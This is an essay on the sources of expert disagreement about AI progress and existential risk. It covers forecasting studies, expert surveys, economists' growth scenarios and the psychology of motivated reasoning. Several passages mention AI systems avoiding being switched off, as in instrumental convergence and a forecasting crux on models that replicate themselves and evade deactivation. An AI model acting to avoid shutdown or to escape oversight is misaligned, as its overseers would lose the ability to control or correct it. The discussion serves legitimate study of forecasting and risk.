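Two people can agree on an AI result and care about the same things, yet expect different futures because they have different ideas about how the world usually changes. One may expect new technology to spread slowly and people to fix problems as they appear, while the other expects a sharp break once machines can do most of what people can do. In Bayesian terms, they have different priors, as Ines and Omar did in the earlier example.

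Koçak and colleagues reconstruct two such pictures from podcast interviews with Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun argues that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough in history, and that advances in AI spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy argues that controlling a superintelligent machine permanently would mean keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a hundred years or more, with no second chance after a fatal mistake. A new benchmark score would do little to show which of them is right.

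### A two-month search for the source of a disagreement

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the most thorough test of this view, an adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. In an adversarial collaboration, people with opposing views work together to find the source of their disagreement. This one concerned the risk from AI rather than what AI systems can do. Its 22 participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

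The institute chose people who disagreed, so the study can't show how common either view is. The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two specialists, had all put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in a 2022 forecasting tournament, where they had stood out for careful reasoning and a cooperative manner. The institute expected the 11 concerned participants to put the risk above 10%. It found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and then a wider search for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. The study mostly compares skilled forecasters with AI specialists, so a difference in outlook is hard to separate from a difference in training.

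Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which the pair summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes.

The median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had begun responding to AI after the release of GPT-4.

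Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement:

| Possible explanation | Result |
|---|---|
| The groups had not engaged with each other's arguments, or did not understand them | Moderate evidence against |
| They expected different things to happen by 2030 | Explains little: the best crux would close about 5% of the gap |
| They had different expectations for the longer term | Substantial evidence for |
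| They had different worldviews that go beyond AI | Some support from the discussions, but no direct test |

### Whether unfamiliarity explains the disagreement

In the 2023 study, each group could summarise the other's best arguments well. Their disagreement is therefore hard to explain by saying that the sceptics hadn't absorbed the arguments for worrying about AI, as critics of the 2022 tournament had suggested about its sceptics. But people can summarise an argument without understanding it deeply, and some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them.

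*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, provides some support for the critics' explanation. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Experts who knew less about safety research also tended to worry less. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

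These links are weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Causation could also run the other way, because people already worried about AI have more reason to read about its safety.

Field randomly assigned each expert one of four short texts to test whether reading would change their minds. Three were warnings about AI or other technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article. None had a statistically significant effect on the experts' views. The test was weak, because the reading took only a few minutes and only 87 experts got that far in the survey. But the sceptics in the 2023 study spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, and their views hardly changed either.

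Field concludes that experts hold one of two worldviews, seeing AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. The beliefs within each worldview tend to go together, but the experts don't divide neatly. In the survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

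Field asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that existing machine-learning methods can produce an AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Safety researchers averaged 3.57, academics 2.40 and people in industry 2.29. All three groups could see the same published systems, so the gap suggests that they extrapolated differently from that evidence. However, the survey included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported it, and only about 10% of the people Field emailed responded.

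### How much a crux is worth

The participants in the 2023 study and the institute's staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all events that might happen by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues compared the most promising ones by calculating how much each answer would be expected to change a person's mind.

They give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happened, she would raise her estimate of the risk to 28%. Her two possible future estimates have to average out to her present one, so her estimate if it doesn't happen, *x*, follows from the other numbers:

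0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × *x* = 20%, which gives *x* ≈ 15.7%.

Alice's estimate will therefore rise by 8 percentage points or fall by 4.3. Weighted by their probabilities, these changes average 5.6 points in size. A question is worth little to her if she is already sure of the answer, or if neither answer would change her mind.

The score that Rosenberg and colleagues use, the value of information, measures each change on a logarithmic scale, because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. If *q* is the old estimate and *p* the new one, the size of a change is

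*p* × log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) × log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

In base-10 logarithms, Alice's two changes average about 0.0045. The most she could score is 0.217, by learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Her question scores about 2% of that, which is about as good as the concerned group's best questions.

A related score measures how much closer the answer would bring two people. The best crux on this measure was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid being deactivated outside a controlled setting. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the score with two participants, whom they call Blake and Yael:

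| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake thinks there is a 15% chance that METR will find these abilities, and Yael says 31.5%. The method combines their answers into 22.2%, so the expected gap is 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points. That is one point less than now, a reduction of just under 5%. (On the logarithmic scale the reduction is 5.35%, which Rosenberg and colleagues express as 1.2 points.)

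If METR found the abilities, Blake and Yael would disagree more, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. Their views would move closer only if METR found nothing, which would reassure Yael.

Sceptics can't consistently expect any question to change their estimates by much. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already amounts to 0.1%. Events before 2030 may also reveal little about the seventy years that follow, and the participants may have missed better questions.

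A low estimate can stay low even after strong evidence. If METR found the abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, still far below the concerned group's 25%. A second, independent finding of the same strength would raise the sceptic's estimate to about 9%, and a third to about 50%.

All these values are rough because people find it hard to predict how they would react to events. One possible crux was whether AI would kill large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. The concerned participants' median estimate of the risk in that case was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question, and 17% when they spent about an hour on a fuller version.

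### What the study shows about capability evidence

One question was whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The median concerned participant thought this 10% likely, and the median sceptic 20%. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk would be 20% if it happened and 24% if it did not. The sceptics' median would be 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it did not. A person can take a proof as overwhelming evidence of mathematical ability and still not think it makes extinction more likely, so these answers don't show that the participants would have been unimpressed by the proofs of 2026. For the same reason, the study can't show whether the two groups would read a benchmark score differently.

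The study does show that people can largely agree about what AI will be able to do and still disagree about the consequences. The median participant in each group was about 90% sure that by 2100 AI would outperform people cognitively in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Yet the concerned group's final estimate of the risk was more than 150 times the sceptics'. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics argued that many important tasks would still need people, that AI's physical abilities would lag behind its cognitive ones, and that society might choose not to deploy the technology widely.

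The two groups disagree partly about timing. The concerned group gave a 35% chance, and the sceptics 7.6%, that at least one of several severe outcomes would happen before 2100. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. Over the next thousand years, the estimates were closer, at 40% and 30%.

Participants also drew opposite conclusions from the same imagined event, in which the world economy grows by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten would become more worried about a catastrophe, eight would become less worried, and four would not change their estimate. Some thought such growth would show that people can control very powerful AI, while others took it as a sign that dangerous AI was close. Sceptics and concerned participants were each divided on this, so the disagreement was not simply between the two groups.

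Rosenberg and colleagues also noticed differences that had little to do with AI. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants more often started from what happened to other species when humans arrived, such as the extinctions of large mammals on most continents. One participant pointed out that the groups set up their calculations in opposite ways. Suppose each calculation has five independent steps, each 50% likely. The probability of catastrophe is about 3% (0.5⁵) if catastrophe requires five things to go wrong, but about 97% if survival requires five things to go right. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but it doesn't determine which outcome should be the default.

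This is the study's weakest evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues inferred the worldviews from what participants wrote and said, and did not test whether a change in worldview would change a forecast. They acknowledge that training, personality and social incentives may also have contributed to the disagreement. For instance, each group's most informative question about events before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. That could reflect either trust in those people's reasoning or peer influence.

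### How economists think AI will affect growth

Researchers can separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about its consequences by asking people to assume a particular level of AI progress. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues did this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. They asked 69 economists to estimate the probability of three scenarios for AI in 2030 and to forecast average annual US growth for 2025–2029 in each. The scenarios were similar to those in the LEAP survey. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

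| Scenario | Average probability | Middle half of economists | Median growth forecast | Middle half of economists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 39% | 17% to 60% | 2.0% | 1.5% to 2.2% |
| Moderate | 47% | 32% to 65% | 2.6% | 2.2% to 3.0% |
| Rapid | 14% | 7% to 20% | 3.3% | 2.9% to 4.5% |

Karger and colleagues then broke down the variance in the economists' growth forecasts. About 84% came from the economists' own uncertainty, 16.1% from disagreement about growth within a given scenario, and 0.3% from disagreement about how likely the scenarios were. About 98% of the disagreement was therefore about the economic effects of AI, and only 2% was about its progress.

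The economist Tom Cunningham had concluded the opposite in 2025. Karger and colleagues quote him as writing, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thought people disagreed mainly about how fast AI would improve, and much less about how quickly businesses would adopt it or how well it could replace human services.

The 0.3% can be this small even though the economists differed widely over AI progress, because those differences matter little to a growth forecast if growth is similar in every scenario. Suppose two economists both expect the median growth rate in each scenario and both give the rapid scenario a 14% chance. One gives the slow scenario 17% and the moderate one 69%, while the other gives them 60% and 26%. Their overall growth forecasts would be 2.6% and 2.3%, only 0.3 percentage points apart, whereas the middle half of the forecasts for the rapid scenario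 alone spans 1.6 points.

The method understates disagreement about AI. Karger and colleagues asked for a full range of growth outcomes only for the rapid scenario and for the economists' overall forecasts, so they had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios in this calculation. As a result, it counts disagreement about whether progress will be slow or moderate as disagreement about economic effects. By a rough calculation, correcting this would raise the figure for disagreement about AI from 0.3% to about 2% and lower the figure for economic effects from 16.1% to about 14%. Economic effects would still account for most of the disagreement.

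The economists may also have imagined different kinds of AI under the same label. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect was small, because the written explanations mostly departed from the scenarios in the same direction, with faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

More fundamentally, the result depends on the economists' belief that even rapid AI progress would raise growth only modestly. If they had all expected 20% growth in the rapid scenario, an economist who gave that scenario a 20% probability would have forecast overall growth more than two percentage points higher than one who gave it 7%, so disagreement about AI progress would have mattered a great deal. Cunningham's conclusion may therefore hold for the wider public debate, which includes people who expect explosive growth, even if it does not hold for these economists. Karger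 and colleagues note that their sample may have missed the most extreme views about AI progress.

The economists' explanations fit the view that experts start from different pictures of how the world changes. When asked why powerful AI would raise growth so little, they most often said it would spread slowly and unevenly, and compared it to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to affect productivity. The survey may have encouraged this answer by prominently displaying historical growth figures.

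### *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*

Two widely read publications from April 2025 set out the opposing pictures. In *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors describe progress that accelerates sharply once AI automates AI research. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect gradual change, like the change electricity and the internet brought. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that a middle ground between the two is hard to find, and that people committed to one worldview have trouble understanding the other. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a response to the original essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, rejects the claims that advanced AI would spread slowly and that its progress has strict "speed limits".

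The two sides still agreed on a good deal in a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025. The statement grew out of a workshop in July, where members of both sides spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. They all expected AI to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. None of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight in 2029.

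They also both expect AI to behave like a normal technology until there is "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. They agree that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, the world would not be normal at all. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that developers can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because they think it needs feedback from the real world, which takes time. The *AI 2027* side sees current systems as early signs of it.

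This difference affects how they read test scores. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that benchmarks have poor construct validity, so even a superhuman score on a programming benchmark would not show that AI can replace software engineers. The *AI 2027* side accepts that there is a gap between benchmark scores and real usefulness but thinks it is smaller, and treats some benchmarks, such as RE-Bench, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. A high score on such tasks is a warning of rapid change if AI research is the main limit on progress, but much weaker evidence of it if the main limit is slow feedback from the real world. This disagreement is more direct evidence than the 2023 study that experts' pictures of how the world changes can affect how they interpret a capability result.

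The two sides' near-term forecasts overlap so much that waiting a year or two may not settle the argument. For instance, both expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The mathematical results of 2026 already cast doubt on that forecast, but a result that surprises both sides favours one only to the extent that its picture made the result less unlikely than the other's did.

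### Debates that turn on something else

The podcast study suggests that this view fits some debates about AI better than others. The debates about jobs and existential risk were mainly about causes and forecasts, but values and definitions mattered much more in the debate about AI companions. In one comparison, Huberman does not dispute Kuyda's measurements showing that such companions reduce loneliness. Better forecasts would not resolve their disagreement, because he questions whether relief from an artificial partner is the good that people wanted in the first place.

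Another pair, Altman and Dalio, both expect AI to eliminate jobs. Their disagreement is partly about how economies change, namely whether the gains will go to a few people and whether displaced workers will recover without government help. But they also disagree about whether the transition is worth the instability and whether a change that benefits people on average still calls for government action.

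The study also gives a reason to doubt Rosenberg and colleagues' impression that concerned people rely more on theoretical arguments and sceptics more on past experience. Once Koçak and colleagues took the topic into account, optimists and pessimists used a similar mix of the five types of premise. But these types are broad. A forecast based on two centuries of economic growth and one based on a theory of machine intelligence fall under the same type, so the two groups could still differ in the way Rosenberg and colleagues describe.

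Speakers often leave their picture of the world unstated. About a third of the causal claims in the podcast arguments were implicit, compared with 9% of the factual claims. The language models had to infer these implicit claims from the rest of the argument. Listeners may therefore hear two experts exchange facts that neither disputes and miss the assumption about cause and effect that divides them.

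## The view that interest and identity bend experts' judgment

When experts don't state their assumptions, their opponents often attribute their conclusions to a motive. They may say that the head of an AI company predicts rapid progress because he is selling AI, or that a professor calls the same results trivial because AI threatens her standing. Both are accusations of motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. It differs from lying because the person sincerely believes the conclusion.

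If motivated reasoning is the main source of disagreement, new evidence will do little to end it, because each side will find fault with whatever evidence it dislikes. Psychologists have good evidence that people sometimes reason this way, but showing that a particular AI expert has done so is much harder.

### How a wish can affect reasoning

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) distinguished between wanting the right answer, whatever it is (an accuracy goal), and wanting a particular answer (a directional goal). Kunda argued that people with directional goals still try to be rational, and accept the conclusion they want only if they can find a justification that would persuade a neutral observer. But what they want affects which memories and rules come to mind. Someone who hopes to do well at university may recall past successes more readily than failures, without realizing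 that a different hope would have brought back different memories.

Experts who search this way can find real flaws in both high and low AI test scores. Leaked questions can inflate a score, and all-or-nothing scoring can hide partial ability. An enthusiast who looks for scoring problems after every low score, but never for leaks after a high one, could make only valid criticisms and still end up too optimistic, while a sceptic who did the reverse would end up too pessimistic.

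In a 1987 experiment, Kunda asked people to read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Heavy consumers might already have believed caffeine was safe, but Kunda found no such difference among men, who presumably held similar beliefs. Among women, the difference appeared only when the article described the risks as serious, which gave heavy consumers something to lose if it was true.

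However, people's wishes only partly determine how they judge evidence. In a later caffeine study, people who disliked the conclusion rated the research methods as weaker than other readers did, but still recognised which parts were strong.

### The death penalty experiment

In the best-known experiment on this subject, from 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper chose 48 Stanford students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it. Each student read about two studies, one finding that the death penalty deters crime and the other that it does not. The researchers had invented both studies and varied which method went with which result, so neither conclusion had better methods behind it overall.

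For each study, the students first saw only the result. They then read about the method, along with criticisms and replies, and rated how well the researchers had done the study on a scale from −8 to 8. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure with 118 people and found a very similar pattern:

| Average rating | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, replication | Opponents, replication |
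|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.02 | −0.56 |
| Study finding no deterrence | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.78 | 2.25 |
| Difference | 3.1 | −1.8 | 3.24 | −2.81 |

Both sides thought the study that agreed with them was better. After reading both studies, the students in 1979 also reported more extreme views, with supporters moving 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty and opponents moving 1.7 points further against it.

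The criticisms seem to have mattered. Opponents of the death penalty reported moving slightly towards it when they had seen only the result of the study finding deterrence, but away from it after reading about the study's methods and flaws. This fits Kunda's account, in which people reject unwelcome evidence when they can find a reason to.

Later research casts doubt on the claim that mixed evidence makes people more extreme. Lord and colleagues had asked the students to judge how much their own views had changed. According to Guess and Coppock, none of the replications that compared people's answers before and after reading found the two sides moving apart. The original experiment also lacked a control group. When Guess and Coppock randomly gave people different amounts of evidence for and against the death penalty, both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence. Kuhn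 and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that mixed evidence polarises people only occasionally.

The biased ratings are much better established. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 experiments in which more than 18,000 Americans judged closely matched information that either suited or challenged their politics. The average correlation between how welcome the information was and how favourably people judged it was 0.245. Roughly converted, this means that a random rating of welcome information would be more favourable than a random rating of unwelcome information about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. The correlation was almost the same for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255).

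### How the same evidence can rationally push people apart

Two people's beliefs can also diverge without any bias. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, show how this could have happened in the death penalty experiment. They imagine a participant, Alice, who is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime. She also thinks there is an 80% chance that most researchers believe it does not.

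Alice assumes that each study has a 90% chance of reaching the correct result if most researchers are right, but only a 50% chance if most are wrong, because of their bias. She reads one study that finds deterrence and one that finds none. The chance of that pair of results is 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% if most researchers are right, and 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% if most are wrong.

| Possibility | Alice's starting probability | Chance of the two results | Product |
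|---|---|---|---|
| It deters crime, and most researchers think it does not | 64% | 25% | 16.00% |
| It deters crime, and most researchers think so | 16% | 9% | 1.44% |
| It does not deter crime, and most researchers think it does | 4% | 25% | 1.00% |
| It does not deter crime, and most researchers think so | 16% | 9% | 1.44% |

The products add up to 19.88%, and the two rows in which the death penalty deters crime make up 17.44 points of that. Alice's confidence therefore rises from 80% to about 88%. She takes the conflicting studies as evidence that researchers are unreliable, and if researchers are wrong, she is probably right. Bob, who holds the opposite beliefs, drops from 20% to about 12%. Both have followed Bayes' rule, so their beliefs can move further apart even if neither cares what the answer is.

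Jern and colleagues claim only that the 1979 results cannot rule out that the students reasoned like this. Kunda had raised a similar objection, that someone with good reason to believe a claim also has reason to suspect a mistake in a study that contradicts it.

Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues tested both accounts in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*. They gave 314 people information about a patient's possible diseases, followed by two conflicting test results. When Bayes' rule implied that people should become surer of their first opinion, 45% did, compared with 31% in a control group. But the average change in confidence was not detectably larger than in the control group, so people moved apart less than the rule implied.

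In a second experiment, with 1,206 people, some participants read that one of the possible answers would raise their taxes by 5%. This did not significantly affect how they changed their minds, and the statistical models that left out motivated reasoning fitted the results better. However, the tax was imaginary, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of a real stake. A further analysis tentatively suggested that personal relevance had affected what people believed before they saw the test results. If so, a motive could influence what people believe at the start without affecting how they update those beliefs.

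The dispute over OpenAI's o3 shows how hard it can be to tell the two accounts apart. On FrontierMath, a benchmark OpenAI had paid for, the released model scored far below the figure the company had announced. Someone who thinks companies exaggerate could take the gap as confirmation, while someone who thinks companies withhold their best systems could take it as a sign that OpenAI had something stronger than it had released. The gap does not show whether each person is reasoning correctly from a different view of how companies behave or has adopted the view that suits them.

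### The motives on each side

People on every side of the debate have motives that could affect their judgment. Many of these motives can also push in either direction:

| Motive | How it could raise someone's estimate of AI | How it could lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, equity and funding | Powerful AI attracts customers and investors to companies, and donors to groups that warn about it | A company that plays down its AI's power may avoid regulation |
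| Professional standing and livelihood | AI researchers' work seems more important | Mathematicians, lawyers and programmers keep the value of their skills |
| A reputation built on a forecast | Someone known for predicting rapid change wants to be right | Someone known for predicting slow change wants to be right |
| Loyalty to a group | Friends and colleagues expect AI to transform the world | Friends and colleagues regard such expectations as hype |

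Some experts have made these accusations openly. Forecasters on the LEAP panel dismissed Demis Hassabis's optimism about the Millennium problems as company talk, and Scott Aaronson wrote that keeping AI away from open problems would serve some mathematicians' careers.

Critics can find a motive for almost any statement, because people can have reasons both to play up AI's effects and to play them down. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, and a cynic could have said that the company wanted to avoid alarming regulators. In November, when its chief credited AI with much of the company's recent gains, the same cynic could have said that he wanted to impress investors. Because this kind of explanation fits both statements equally well, it could not have predicted either one.

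### Testing the charge against forecasts

If financial interest makes people overestimate AI, those with the most to gain should make the boldest forecasts. Company leaders do make bolder forecasts than the LEAP panel. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that industry leaders predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, and that some expected overall unemployment of at least 10% to 20% by 2030.

But AI company leaders could be more optimistic without being biased. They see unreleased systems, and people who already expect rapid progress are more likely to start or join an AI company. That difference in who joins could produce a large gap in opinion even if nobody's job changed their mind. Suppose 200 of 1,000 researchers expect rapid progress. Half of those 200 join AI companies, as do a tenth of the other 800. The companies then employ 180 researchers, 100 of whom (56%) expect rapid progress,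 compared with 100 of the 820 researchers elsewhere (12%).

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the beliefs of the LEAP panel's industry experts and those of its other experts. This counts against the idea that working in the industry generally makes people much more optimistic, and against the idea that the industry mainly attracts optimists, though either could still be true of company leaders.

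It is a weak test, however, because only about a quarter of the industry panelists worked at the five large AI companies the institute counted. Many of the rest may have had little to gain from a particular forecast. The survey may also have reduced any bias the panelists had. Kunda describes experiments in which people who expected to justify their judgments relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. LEAP's panelists explain their forecasts in writing and can win prizes for accuracy, whereas company leaders may gain more from attention than from being right. The same person might therefore give a cautious forecast in the survey and a bold one on stage. Comparing the same person's forecasts in both settings would be a better test than comparing different people.

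### Why peers' opinions matter

Group loyalty is harder to measure than money, but the 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk provides a clue. For both the sceptical and the concerned participants, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about the risk.

Rosenberg and colleagues offer two explanations. Participants may defer to the people around them, in which case belonging to a group shapes what they believe. Or they may treat their peers' opinions as information. If people whose reasoning they trust have changed their minds by 2030, something surprising has probably come to light. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely but did not test it. Aumann's theorem would also lead one to expect it, since another person's opinion can summarise evidence one hasn't seen.

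Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing a participant everything that had changed her peers' minds. If she had been using their opinions as information, those opinions should matter much less once she could examine the evidence herself. Researchers could also check whether she gave as much weight to someone from the opposing group whose forecasting record was as good as her peers'. Ignoring that person would suggest loyalty, unless she had some other reason to doubt their judgment.

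The groups do not seem to have been cohesive. One sceptic considered themselves concerned about the risk and belonged to the sceptical group only "technically", because their estimate was so much lower than some others'.

The lack of convergence in that study isn't good evidence of bias either, because scholars in other fields also seldom abandon their theories after working with an opponent. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked 29 scholars about such projects. About 34% said beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave more complicated answers. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". All 29 had completed or nearly completed their projects, so they may have been more open-minded than most.

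### Why a motive does not show a bias

A motive is a good reason to give less weight to what someone says. Suppose the head of an AI company would predict rapid progress 95% of the time if it were coming and 80% of the time if it were not. His prediction has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.8, or about 1.2, so it would raise a listener's estimate of the chance of rapid progress from 30% to only 34%. A well-known sceptic might make the same prediction 50% of the time if rapid progress were coming and 5% if it were not. Her prediction has a likelihood ratio of 10, so it would raise the listener's estimate from 30% to 81%.

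The listener doesn't need to know whether greed, loyalty or a cheerful temperament makes the company head so ready to predict rapid progress. In each case, his prediction is weak evidence for rapid progress, but it isn't evidence against it.

This also explains why praise is especially informative when it comes from people with a reason to withhold it. Dana Moshkovitz had good reason to be disappointed when an AI system proved the Unique Games Conjecture before she could, but she said people had a lot to learn from its proof.

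Motives matter much less when other people can check the evidence. OpenAI's interest in a famous proof has no effect on whether each step passes a computer check. That interest matters more for claims outsiders can't check, such as how many problems the company tried or how little human help the system received.

Accusations of bias can themselves be biased. When Ditto and colleagues asked 951 Americans, Democrats and Republicans each rated the other party as substantially more biased than their own. Kahan notes in *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that researchers have found that scientists, too, at least sometimes judge evidence according to which conclusions they want to see vindicated.

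Better evidence of bias would come from the same person judging matched results differently depending on which side the results favour. Researchers could give staff at two AI companies the same invented report of one company's model beating the other's, and randomly vary which company is named as the winner. If the staff of each company rated the test's methods 7 out of 10 when their own model won and 5 when it lost, that would suggest bias. If everyone, including outsiders, gave a 7 when Company A won and a 5 when Company B won, they would probably be relying on Company A's better reputation.

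Even the first pattern might not be due to bias, because employees know their own company's models best and may have good reason to expect them to win. To test this, the researchers could choose half of the participants at random and, before anyone reads the report, promise them a bonus linked to one company's share price. Random assignment would make the two groups similar in knowledge and beliefs, so a clear difference in their ratings would probably be due to the bonus.

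There is little direct evidence on how interest and identity affect AI experts' judgment. The main experiments on motivated reasoning concern politics and health. LEAP's comparison uses a person's field as a rough substitute for their financial stake, so it can't separate the effect of owning shares, or of fearing for one's livelihood, from other differences between fields.

Research on politics offers a model for a fairer test. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) brought together scholars who disagreed about whether conservatives, extremists or neither are especially unwilling to change their minds. The scholars listed 44 ways to measure this but all agreed on only one, which was how far people change a belief when they see evidence. They then tested matched pairs of political claims on about 2,000 people to find pairs that favoured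 neither side.

In the main studies, with 6,181 participants, conservatives were very slightly less willing than liberals to change their minds. As a rough conversion, a randomly chosen conservative would be more rigid than a randomly chosen liberal about 51% of the time. People with extreme views were also slightly more rigid on most measures. Bowes and colleagues conclude that broad claims of a strong link between ideology and rigidity are probably unwarranted. AI enthusiasts and sceptics could design a similar test together, using matched reports of AI successes and failures.

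## What happened when predictions could be checked

It is hard to show that a motive has biased an expert's judgment, but anyone can compare a dated forecast with what happened. Several groups have published numerical forecasts about AI since 2022, and many of those forecasts have passed their deadlines or described events that have already happened.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

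By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to four AI results that came about:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
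| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The last column gives a likelihood ratio for each result. Any one of these results should have moved someone who had trusted the two groups equally on AI towards the experts by a factor of two to four. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, but the combined evidence is much weaker than that because the results were not independent. All four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models.

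Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about green technology, which made their forecasts less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year. The median forecast was 32 times too high among superforecasters and 60 times too high among experts. AI experts also expected faster change than superforecasters did, but their forecasts were more accurate.

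Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored at about the level of the bottom 3% of participants.

Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that both rules suit questions about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and many of the questions were of these kinds. Taking the median of all the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

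### Why a good record says little about long-term risk

The institute had hoped to learn whose views on existential risk deserved more trust. It found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the risks by 2100.

A few years of results can't show which side is right. Suppose a worried forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe between 2022 and 2100 at 20%, a sceptic puts it at 0.1%, and each spreads the risk evenly over the 78 years. The worried forecaster gives a 99.2% chance of no catastrophe in the first three years and the sceptic gives more than 99.99%, so three years without one favour the sceptic by a factor of only 1.008.

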